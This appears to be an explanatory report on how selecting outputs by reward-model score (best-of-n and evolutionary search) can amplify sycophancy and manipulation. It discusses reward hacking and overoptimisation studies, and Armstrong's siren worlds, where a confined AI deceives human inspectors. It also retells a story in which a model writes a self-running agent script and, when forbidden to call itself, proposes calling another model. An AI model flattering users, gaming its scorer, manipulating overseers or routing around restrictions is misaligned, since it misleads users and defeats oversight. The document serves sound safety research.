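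Raters may favour agreement for at least two reasons. An agreeing reply can seem kinder, even when the rater knows that the user is wrong. The rater may also share the user's misconception and think the agreeing reply is correct. The second reason led Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, but they did not test this.

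There is modest evidence that raters prefer replies that match the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it.

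Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three datasets for this bias by grading how strongly each reply agreed with the user. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable reply in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, the crowdworker dataset from which Sharma and colleagues had drawn their pairs, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects ratings in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims, where agreeing is the right response.

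The datasets differed most on false claims about moral or personal matters, where the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment had a margin of 2.3 points against it. The high figure for Chatbot Arena is consistent with the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts but does not establish it, because the datasets also differ in their instructions, their topics and the models that wrote the replies.

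### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested whether tilt predicts the effect of selection. In some prompts, the user asked a question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and then added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged an answer the model had already given by asking "Are you sure?"

Researchers generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user's view had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

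The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt, which they had measured on one model's responses, and ran best-of-n sampling with a different language model that had not been told to agree or disagree. As the tilt predicted, the proportion of selected responses that were sycophantic rose with n on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on the rest.

The tilt may reflect more than agreement. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly, more assertively or at greater length, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also have no error to correct, including one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Still, the same procedure moved sycophancy in opposite directions on the two sets of prompts, which is hard to explain if the tilt had nothing to do with agreement.

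The tilt favoured correction on most prompts, so the experiment does not imply that best-of-n sampling makes chatbots more sycophantic overall. Sharma and colleagues tested selection with the reward model used to train Claude 2, an earlier chatbot from Anthropic. Selecting from up to 32 replies made the chosen replies less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But they were still more sycophantic than replies selected with the same reward model when its input included a request for truthful answers.

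A more recent test found almost no amplification. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied replies that could weaken users' own judgement, for example by giving a verdict on a personal moral question that the user had left to the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard reward model to select the best of n replies. The rate of disempowering replies did not change substantially as n increased. Yet in a separate set of real conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with disempowering potential. A reward model may not select for a property that users like, since it may have learned from other people's choices or from other criteria.

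### From agreement to influence

These experiments measure what the selected replies contain, not how they affect what users believe. If a user believes that muscle turns into fat, a reply that agrees leaves that belief in place, whereas a correction might change it. A search that favours agreement could therefore select replies with less influence on what users believe. Agreement would count as influence only if it made users surer of their view, more extreme or readier to act on it.

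In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than the other group did. They also rated their chatbot's replies more highly. Every participant used a chatbot, so these differences in views could have arisen because the affirming chatbot hardened people's views, the other softened them, or both.

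Replies can also make people more certain without making them more accurate. In an online experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer, much as if they had seen only evidence that fitted their first guess.

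Two later experiments found less effect on opinions and decisions. One of them, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), assigned 200 people to four versions of a chatbot, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree even at the expense of accuracy. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6% with the ordinary chatbot. Users also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest effect on opinions.

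Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a larger experiment that included a comparison without a chatbot. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted it would drive them apart.

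A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic had almost no average effect on decisions compared with no chatbot. The extra agreement removed most of the ordinary chatbot's influence, as one would expect if agreement mainly leaves people's initial choices unchanged. This result covers only decisions made after a few minutes of conversation. Sycophancy could still make people more certain, or have stronger effects in personal conflicts, where Cheng and colleagues found such effects.

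In all of these experiments, the researchers set the chatbot's behaviour or used its default instead of selecting replies by score, so the experiments test whether agreement affects people. Shapira and colleagues test whether selection increases agreement. Combining these results requires knowing which part of an agreeable reply the scorer rewards. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, three experiments with 3,285 people, sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. The one-sided choice of facts accounted for that effect, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the balance of arguments predicted changes in decisions better than flattery did. If raters reward the replies they enjoy, a search may select mostly for validation, and will change opinions only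 as far as validating replies also omit opposing facts.

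## How the effect grows with the strength of the search

Drawing more candidates amplifies whatever a scorer favours at the top of its ranking, but the effect usually grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. If the charity drew 1,000 drafts instead of 16, it would use about 60 times as much computing, but under standard statistical assumptions the winner's expected lead over an average draft would less than double. This pattern can fail when rare drafts have extreme effects or when the search changes its own generator as it goes.

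### Measures of search strength

The simplest measure of the strength of the search is log₂ n, in bits, where n is the number of drafts to choose from. Picking one of 16 drafts takes 4 bits, and picking one of 1,000 takes about 10. Each doubling of n adds one bit.

Researchers more often report the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of winners has moved from the generator's ordinary output. To compute it, take each winning text, work out how many times likelier selection has made it, take the natural logarithm, and average over winners. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Selection multiplies the probability of a text at score quantile U by n × Uⁿ⁻¹, so the logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) × ln U. Among winners, ln U averages −1/n, which gives

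KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. The bit count is higher (4 bits, or 2.8 nats, at n = 16) because it reflects the full factor of n by which selection raises the probability of the best text the generator could write. The KL divergence averages over all winners, and most of them get a smaller increase.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. However many times it is sampled, selection can at most raise one output's probability from 50% to 100%, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly right when the generator seldom writes the same text twice, as with a long charity appeal, but it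 overstates the divergence when the generator gives almost the same short answer every time.

### At most n times as likely

Best-of-n sampling can return a certain kind of text only if at least one of the n drafts is of that kind. If each draft has probability p of being of that kind, the probability that at least one of them is of that kind is at most n × p. Selection therefore makes any kind of text at most n times as likely, whatever the scorer rewards.

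The exact distribution of winners leads to the same bound. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, write the probability that a text wins as Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher than the text and F⁻ is the share that score strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, F − F⁻ is the text's ordinary probability. The expression factors into

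(F − F⁻) × (Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻² × F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹)

The second bracket has n terms, each at most 1, so the text is selected with at most n times its ordinary probability. Adding these probabilities over all the texts in a class gives the same bound for the class.

A single best-of-n search is unlikely to find a kind of text that the generator almost never writes. Suppose a generator writes an irresistibly manipulative appeal once in a billion drafts. With n = 1,000, such an appeal wins less than once in a million searches, even if the scorer ranks it above everything else. But a service that ran a million searches a day could still release about one such appeal daily. Much smaller searches can select for properties that are already fairly common. In the earlier example, where manipulative drafts made up the top 1%, 100 candidates were enough to make 63% of winners manipulative.

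Base rates are also hard to measure. If someone reads 10,000 ordinary drafts and finds no manipulative ones, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At n = 1,000, that rate could make a quarter of the selected drafts manipulative.

### When score and influence are normally distributed

The n-fold bound limits how often rare texts appear, but it does not say how much the average influence of the winner rises. For that, the covariance formula needs an assumption about how score and influence vary together. The usual one is that both follow normal distributions, with correlation ρ. A draft that scores one standard deviation above average then has, on average, an influence ρ standard deviations above average, so

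expected gain in influence = ρ × σ × mₙ

Here σ is the standard deviation of influence among the generator's drafts, and mₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates (n) | Bits | KL bound (nats) | mₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.51 |
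| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 4.86 |

Going from 12 to 1,000 candidates only doubles the gain, and increasing the number to 1,000,000 raises the gain by just another 50%. The persuasion experiments described later used 12 and 20 candidates, and the gain from 20 is about 15% larger than the gain from 12.

Suppose the results of the charity's drafts have a standard deviation of 8.5 donors per 1,000 supporters, and ρ is 0.4. The best-scoring of 16 drafts then brings in 6 more donors per 1,000 than an average draft, the same lead as in the earlier example. The best-scoring of 1,000 drafts would bring in 11 more than average. Keeping to 16 drafts but raising ρ to 0.8 would bring in 12 more, so a scorer that tracks readers' reactions more closely can matter more than a much longer search.

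Mroueh (2024) proves a related limit in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. If a quantity has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method of shifting the generator's output can raise its average by more than σ × √(2 × KL). For best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, close to the 3.24 achieved when outputs are scored by the quantity itself. The limit applies to influence as well as to score, so a cleverer selection method with the same KL divergence could not do much better.

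The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that ρ is constant. A correlation measured on typical drafts, like an average tilt, can be misleading about the top 1%, where nearly all the winners of a search with n = 1,000 fall.

### Heavy tails

In a normal distribution, a value at least five standard deviations above average turns up about once in 3.5 million draws. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, so extreme values are much more common. The number of times people forward a message might be distributed this way, with most messages forwarded rarely or never and a few spreading widely.

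Suppose the chance that a draft gets more than x forwards per 1,000 recipients is 1/x², for x of at least 1. An average draft gets 2. If the scorer ranks drafts perfectly by forwards, the best of 12 gets about 6 on average and the best of 1,000 about 56. The gain over an average draft rises thirteenfold, from 4 to 54, compared with a doubling under the normal distribution. The chance that a single supporter donates cannot grow like this because it cannot exceed 1, whereas forwards and shares have a much higher limit.

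Tails also determine whether selection mainly amplifies the quality or the error in a score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and select the outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than quality, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected outputs eventually falls back to that of unselected ones. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound.

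An earlier essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023), explains the difference with pictures. Suppose an output scores 6. If quality and error both follow the same normal distribution, the most likely explanation is 3 points of each, because two moderately high values occur together far more often than one extreme value. If both have heavy tails, the most likely explanation is that nearly all 6 points came from one of them. When the error has the heavier tail, they probably came from the error.

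When readers score the texts, the "error" can be influence that nobody asked for. If the charity's staff rate drafts for clarity, flattery that raises a rating is an error of this kind. If flattery greatly raises the ratings of a few drafts, and clarity never raises a rating that much, a strong search will return drafts that are unusually flattering but no clearer than most. If flattery can add only a little to a rating, a strong search will mostly find clearer drafts.

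Existing reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a small chatbot with a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. A scorer can still have serious flaws that sampling from an ordinary generator will almost never reach. Kwa and colleagues also used an optimisation program to construct strings of tokens with unusually high scores, and the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own texts. The chatbot was so unlikely to write that string that best-of-n sampling would need a number of draws about 580 digits long to have a reasonable chance of finding it.

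The independence assumption is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero and has light tails. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all others, so the scorer judges the best outputs perfectly. One of those outputs scores above 6 only if its quality is above 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. More than one in a thousand mediocre outputs score above 6 by luck, so nearly all the top scorers are mediocre, however strong the search is.

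A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's essay objects that an expert can normally judge a research proposal well, but if the proposal contains "superhumanly clever manipulation", the link between the expert's opinion and the proposal's merit breaks down completely. Such manipulation is not random noise added to a fair judgement. The heavy-tail theorem also understates the possible harm, because it assumes independent errors, and with those, selected outputs are at worst as good as unselected ones. Selection makes outputs worse than that only if the features that earn undeserved points also tend to lower quality, as they would if the most misleading appeals scored highest.

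### Evolutionary search

Best-of-n sampling draws all its candidates from one fixed generator, so the whole search can make a property at most n times as common. In evolutionary search, that limit applies only within a round, because each round starts from new parents. Keeping the top 10% of drafts can make a property up to ten times as common among the parents. If the new drafts inherit it, the next round can multiply its share again. Over ten rounds, the limits multiply to ten billion, so a property that starts in one in a billion drafts could become common.

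Animal breeders have a formula for how fast such a process moves, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

In the equation R = h²S, S is how far the selected parents' average exceeds their generation's average, h² (heritability) is the share of that difference that their offspring keep on average, and R is the resulting gain from one generation to the next. In a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If they are the parents and heritability is 0.3, each round of selection raises the average by about 0.53 standard deviations.

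After ten rounds, the average draft scores about 5.3 standard deviations above the original average. The original generator would write a draft that scores that high about once in 17 million draws. With 100 drafts per round, the charity would have scored only 1,000 drafts. If it had drawn 1,000 drafts from the original generator at once, the best one would be expected to score 3.2 standard deviations above the original average.

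This calculation assumes that each round restores the variation that selection removes. If the surviving drafts instead grow more alike, and the standard deviation shrinks by a fifth each round, ten rounds gain less than 2.4 standard deviations, and the charity would have done better to draw 1,000 independent drafts. Evolutionary search therefore works well only if the variation step keeps producing drafts that differ from their parents but retain what made the parents score well. The heritability of 0.3 is only an illustration, and an engineer could estimate the value for a real system by comparing the scores of revised drafts with those of their parents.

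The formula describes gains in the score. Readers' reactions grow stronger as the score rises only if the inherited features that raise the score also influence readers. If the scorer is a reward model that gives long sentences undeservedly high scores, ten rounds could produce very long sentences that persuade nobody.

### When quality rises and then falls

The standard picture of strong search comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, selected outputs with the small models, and checked the winners with the large one. As n increased, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. The large model's scores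 fitted a simple curve:

quality gain = d × (α − β × d), with d = √KL

α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly errors reduce it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at n = 11, all the gains would be gone by about n = 1,050. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

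Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, true quality always rises with the score, but by less than the score suggests. Such noise would therefore not produce this fall in quality. Kwa and colleagues think the fall comes from a link between error and quality, because the features that fool a small reward model may also make a text worse.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) has since proved that, with an imperfect reward model, the performance of best-of-n sampling can decline once n, the number of candidates, passes a critical value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible patterns as n grows: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

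A bounded measure of quality can have more than one turning point as n grows, contrary to their theorem. Suppose good drafts occupy the ranks from the 50th to the 90th percentile, along with the top 0.1%. The winning draft is then good 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, about 5% at n = 45, and 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if quality changes direction no more than once as rank increases. A developer who doesn't know whether this condition is met cannot assume that a trend seen at a few values of n will continue.

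Newer experiments have replaced the stand-in judge with objective measures. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to select from up to 512 responses by a small language model to questions with known answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on difficult reasoning tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual responses that the reward model had not learned to judge. Such responses rarely appear among a few candidates, but when there are 512, one of them often gets the highest score.

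More candidates can also make it more likely that a bad output is mistaken for a good one. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025), the number of selected responses that failed a minimum standard of acceptability more than doubled when the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Scores learned from comparisons don't include a threshold below which a response is unacceptable.

An experiment with simulated robots shows that the effect of more search depends on the scorer. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected robot movements with an accurate simulator and with versions containing deliberate errors. Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with the accurate simulator and to 47.0% with the faulty ones, so more search still helped on average. But on one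 group of tasks, which the researchers picked out because it showed the problem clearly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

Filtering out movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. In one test with such a filter, the number of decisions that selected an unsafe movement rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. The filter removed the dangers that the simulator could detect, but a larger n produced more dangers that it missed. A charity that told its scorer to reject manipulative drafts could have the same problem with manipulation that the scorer fails to recognise. A later section describes milder selection rules that can reduce this effect.

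None of these experiments both varied n and measured how human readers reacted. Gao and colleagues judged outputs with a reward model, Yu and colleagues with an answer key, and Khattar and colleagues with a simulator. The earlier sycophancy experiments varied n but examined the selected replies, not the people who read them. Estimates of how influence grows with n therefore depend on the mathematics and on assumptions about the scorer.

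Influence could rise or fall as quality declines. Texts that win by exploiting a reward model's quirks may be strange or garbled, in which case readers will ignore them. But if the winners exploit weaknesses that the reward model learned from human raters, influence could keep rising while accuracy falls. An experiment could distinguish these two cases by keeping the generator and scorer fixed, selecting winners at several values of n, and showing them to new readers. The values should be widely spaced because small changes in n have small effects. With ρ = 0.4, going from 12 candidates to 20 would raise average influence by only about a tenth of the standard deviation between drafts.

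### Search strength and generator capability

A search can also return more influential texts without being any stronger, if the generator's capability, meaning what it ordinarily writes, has improved. In the earlier example, a generator wrote an irresistible appeal once in a billion drafts, and searching 1,000 candidates could raise the chance of returning one to at most one in a million. If a newer model wrote such appeals once in a thousand drafts, and the scorer ranked them highest, a search of the same strength (n = 1,000) would return one 63% of the time.

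A better generator may gain less from selection. Gao and colleagues compared two language models, one with five times as many parameters as the other. The larger model wrote better responses to begin with, but selecting among them improved quality less. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, so in this comparison the safe amount of search depended little on the generator's size. Two models are too few to establish a general rule.

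Huang and colleagues show that a scorer's errors do more damage when the generator has poor coverage, meaning that it rarely produces the responses one hopes to find. If it produces the ideal response once in 100 draws, then in the worst case any selection method loses at least 2.5 times the scorer's typical error. If it does so once in 10,000 draws, the minimum loss rises to 25 times that error. Finding a rare good response takes more draws, and those draws include more responses that the scorer overrates.

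In evolutionary search, the strength of the search is harder to separate from the capability of the model because a language model often writes the revisions. A more capable model may preserve more of what made the parent drafts score well and still find new variations, which raises both heritability and the spread of candidates. Ten rounds with the same number of drafts and the same selection rule would then change the output more.

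## The argument that manipulation needs no agent

The formulas show how selection changes the share of manipulative outputs, given how common they are and how well they score. A philosophical argument goes further and holds that a strong enough search will end up choosing one. It has five premises:

1. Some possible outputs would manipulate the people who read them.
2. Some of these outputs score higher than every honest output.
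3. A strong enough search reaches them.
4. Their effect carries over from the scorer to readers.
5. None of this requires an agent, meaning a system that represents its effects on people and pursues them.

If all five premises hold, readers can receive a manipulative text even though nothing in the system set out to manipulate them. A weaker version of the second premise would be enough for a modest conclusion. When manipulative drafts were spread over the top 5% of scores, they became more common among the winners but never exceeded 20%. They make up all the winners only if they outscore every other draft.

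In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, set out a version of the argument about a search through possible futures instead of texts.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong's argument starts with an agent and then removes it. He first imagines a malevolent superintelligence whose makers have confined it so well that it can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, with accurate instructions for bringing each one about. If the inspectors approve a world, it becomes real. The AI can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show.

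Its best choice is a siren world, which seems irresistibly attractive and conceals something terrible. A future universe is vast, while the inspectors can judge it only by their values and a few summary measures, and can look in only a limited number of places, so there is plenty of room to hide suffering. Armstrong imagines falling for such a world slowly. At first it looks complicated and wrong, but something in it seems worth a closer look. Each closer look seems to confirm some half-formed idea about what makes a life good, and every doubt turns into a new confirmation.

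The next step removes the evil AI designer, which was needed only to show that siren worlds can exist. A siren world is possible whether or not anyone designs it, so a program that ranked every possible world by how well it passed inspection would find the same siren world and rank it just as high.

Armstrong argues that a bad world need not hide anything to pass inspection. His example is the marketing world, which is the world that most impresses the inspectors. People there might go around announcing that they are happy in case somebody is listening, which people in a good world don't do, and the world could be terrible in every respect that the inspectors fail to check. This is his answer to the objection that good worlds should outnumber siren worlds because a siren world needs extra machinery to conceal its misery.

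If the inspectors add more checks, the search also selects for worlds that pass them. Suppose the inspectors rank worlds by a summary measure, run the best ones through automated checks, and look briefly at the result. The search will favour worlds that score well on the summary, pass the checks and appeal to the inspectors. Armstrong counts every method of judging the worlds as part of the criterion, so no check is independent of the search.

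This is convincing for an unlimited search, but checks still affect how much searching it takes before a manipulative draft is likely to be selected. Suppose manipulative drafts make up the top-scoring 1% of the charity's drafts, and the charity adds three filters. Each filter misses one manipulative draft in ten and never rejects an honest one. If the misses are independent, only about one surviving draft in 100,000 is manipulative. The best of 100 survivors is then manipulative about 0.1% of the time, compared with 63% without filters, and reaching 63% again would take about 100,000 survivors. If all three filters miss the same drafts, the best of 100 survivors is manipulative about 10% of the time, the same as with one filter.

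### Whether manipulation outscores honesty

Guilt trips and chain letters are familiar examples of texts that manipulate people. Armstrong's siren worlds require a much stronger effect, an output that hardly any inspector could resist, perhaps because something like a series of coloured flashes exploits a flaw in the brain. He offers this as a possibility, without evidence. The argument about texts doesn't require such an output, because a draft that manipulates a few more supporters than usual is already manipulative.

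The claim that manipulation scores highest is harder to establish. A commenter on Armstrong's essay asked why the world that ranks highest on inspection should be worse than an ordinary acceptable world. The top-ranked world may not be the most valuable one, but that doesn't mean its value is low. If inspection score and true value were unrelated among acceptable worlds, the top-ranked world would be as good, on average, as an acceptable world picked at random. The commenter argued that even this assumption is pessimistic, because people design their inspections to track value.

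Armstrong replies by imagining a contest between two superintelligences. Each runs a world, and an outside observer will rate both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know. One world contains people who are independently happy and not compelled by anyone. The other contains puppets that can be made to do anything or appear to feel anything, and the observer cannot tell the difference. The superintelligence with the puppets is better able to get a high rating.

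Honest drafts are a subset of all possible drafts, so the highest score among all drafts is at least as high as the highest score among honest ones. Whether it is higher depends on the scorer. A rater may reward flattery or mark it down, while flattery doesn't affect a proof checker's result.

The commenter's point is also partly right. A manipulative draft that wins on score is not necessarily worse in other ways than an honest one, but it will tend to be worse if the manipulation replaces something useful. In a short appeal, for example, a sentence hinting at blame might leave no room for the repair costs. Whether this happens has to be checked case by case.

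### How rare the dangerous outputs are

In Armstrong's argument, the danger depends on the size of the search. A thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to include a siren or marketing world, but they would also be unlikely to include a good world. Finding good worlds would probably take a search of at least a trillion. More searching therefore improves the best honest option but also raises the chance of finding a siren or marketing world.

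The same commenter objected that a smaller search does not change the proportions. If traps are a certain fraction of all worlds, they are on average the same fraction of any random sample. Armstrong answered with invented numbers. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a trap, meaning a siren or marketing world. A sample of 10¹⁰¹ worlds would contain about ten acceptable ones on average, and the chance that it contained even one trap would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. The proportions are the same, but the search returns only the top-ranked world, and a trap ranks highest whenever one is present. The danger therefore depends on whether the sample contains any traps.

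The best amount of searching therefore depends on how common each kind of world is and how bad a trap would be. If every world were acceptable, the best sample size would be one. Another option discussed in the thread is to take the first acceptable world, which avoids ranking.

Unlike random worlds, texts from a modern language model are often good. If one in ten of the charity's drafts is good and one in a billion is irresistibly manipulative, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing a good draft and about a 1 in 20 million chance of containing an irresistible one, in line with the n-fold bound. The charity has little reason to search further, so it can stay well below the dangerous range.

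Rarity gives much less protection against ordinary manipulation. If one draft in 100 hints at blame and those drafts score highest, the top-scoring draft of 50 will hint at blame about 40% of the time. No sample size is large enough to reliably find the best honest drafts but small enough to reliably avoid manipulative ones this common. The rarity objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a modest search will find an irresistible text, but only a weak reason to doubt that it will often choose a guilt trip. A more capable generator or several rounds of evolution can also make a once-rare text common.

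### Where knowledge of human weaknesses would come from

A procedure that compares numbers contains no information about guilt or vanity. If the texts it selects exploit either one, that information must have come from the generator, the scorer or feedback from people.

The generator has to supply most of the skill. Choosing one draft from 16 adds at most 4 bits of information, while specifying a particular 200-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 3,100 bits. A generator that produced tokens at random would practically never write a readable sentence, so a search of any realistic size would find nothing worth selecting. A language model can write a guilt trip because its training text contains many of them.

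The scorer determines which of these skills are selected. A reward model reproduces its raters' weaknesses. If a spelling checker ranked the same 16 drafts instead, drafts that hint at blame would be chosen no more often than by chance, unless they also happened to have better spelling.

Feedback can add information that neither the generator nor the scorer had at the start. A rule that changes random pixels contains no theory of vision, but if viewers rate each picture, every round of ratings adds some information about how their visual systems respond. Such a search could find a weakness that nobody has described, but it is slow and expensive because people have to supply the ratings.

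An experimenter could separate the three sources by changing one at a time. Unselected drafts show what the generator contributes. Ranking the same drafts with a reward model, and again with a scorer that contains no human judgements, would show what the reward model adds. To measure the effect of feedback, the experimenter could run two evolutionary searches from the same drafts, one with real reactions and one with the reactions shuffled among the drafts.

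### From the scorer to the reader

Armstrong's thought experiment leaves out whether a text that wins over its scorer will also persuade other readers. The inspectors who fall for a siren world are the ones scoring it, so it doesn't need to win over anyone else. But a charity appeal chosen by a reward model has to persuade supporters who took no part in the scoring.

Some transfer is likely because people have much in common, but an output can also win by exploiting something peculiar to the scorer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example from geophysics, in which researchers used an evolutionary search to infer the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The search produced layouts that scored very well on a standard geological measure by exploiting its formula, but an expert saw chaotic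 piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept.

The premise about transfer therefore needs experiments with people more than the other premises do. Whether it holds depends on how much the scorer's weaknesses resemble the reader's, which thought experiments cannot settle.

### Whether danger requires an agent

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) defends the last premise with a story about a language model that seems to lack what people fear in an agent. It has no wants, makes no long plans and keeps no memory between runs. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The user then asks for a better way, and it outputs a short script.

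The script would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the resulting code. This makes it a simple agent, with a goal and a routine for pursuing it. According to the essay, the model wrote the script because training had made it good at answering questions, not because it wished to become an agent. A program that tries many approaches at once is a good answer to this question.

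The user in the story doesn't run the script, but the essay imagines what might happen if they did. The code might crash, place a large number of orders, or grow into a network of programs that call the model, improve themselves and eventually kill everyone. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests calling a different one. The essay's title reflects its argument that the danger comes from optimisation, which brings dangerous options within reach, and that agents are just an effective way of carrying them out.

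One commenter found the essay frustrating because they thought it started from an intuition and presented elaborate explanations of it as an argument. To the commenter, claims such as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" are clearly false on any reasonable definition of the terms, and seem to make sense only at a level of abstraction too high to be useful.

The objection is a good one, but the premise can still hold. Even if agency and optimisation power are closely linked, some searches without agency may be strong enough to select a manipulative text. The link affects how strong such searches can get. A blind search would need about 700 million draws for an even chance of finding a text that its generator writes once in a billion, while a planner with a good model of the readers might write such a text at the first attempt.

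The paperclip story is also weaker evidence about manipulation than about danger in general. The essay says that the model "conceived of what the result of the program would be", so the script's generator did represent consequences, even if it had no lasting goal. The script also manipulates nobody. The user reads it, understands it and declines to run it. The essay admits that this would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the script run.

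*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary device with no mind, the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to try to save his mother from a burning building. He defines success by her distance from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump works like best-of-n sampling applied to futures. It keeps the future that scores well, and the man's measure of success did not penalise explosions.

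The pump has a safeguard, a Regret Button that the user can press if the result is upsetting. Futures in which someone presses it are almost certain to be reset. In the story, a burning beam crushes the man before he can reach the button. As in Armstrong's point about extra inspection, the check became one more condition for the outcome to meet. A future in which the man had been persuaded not to mind the result would also have met that condition.

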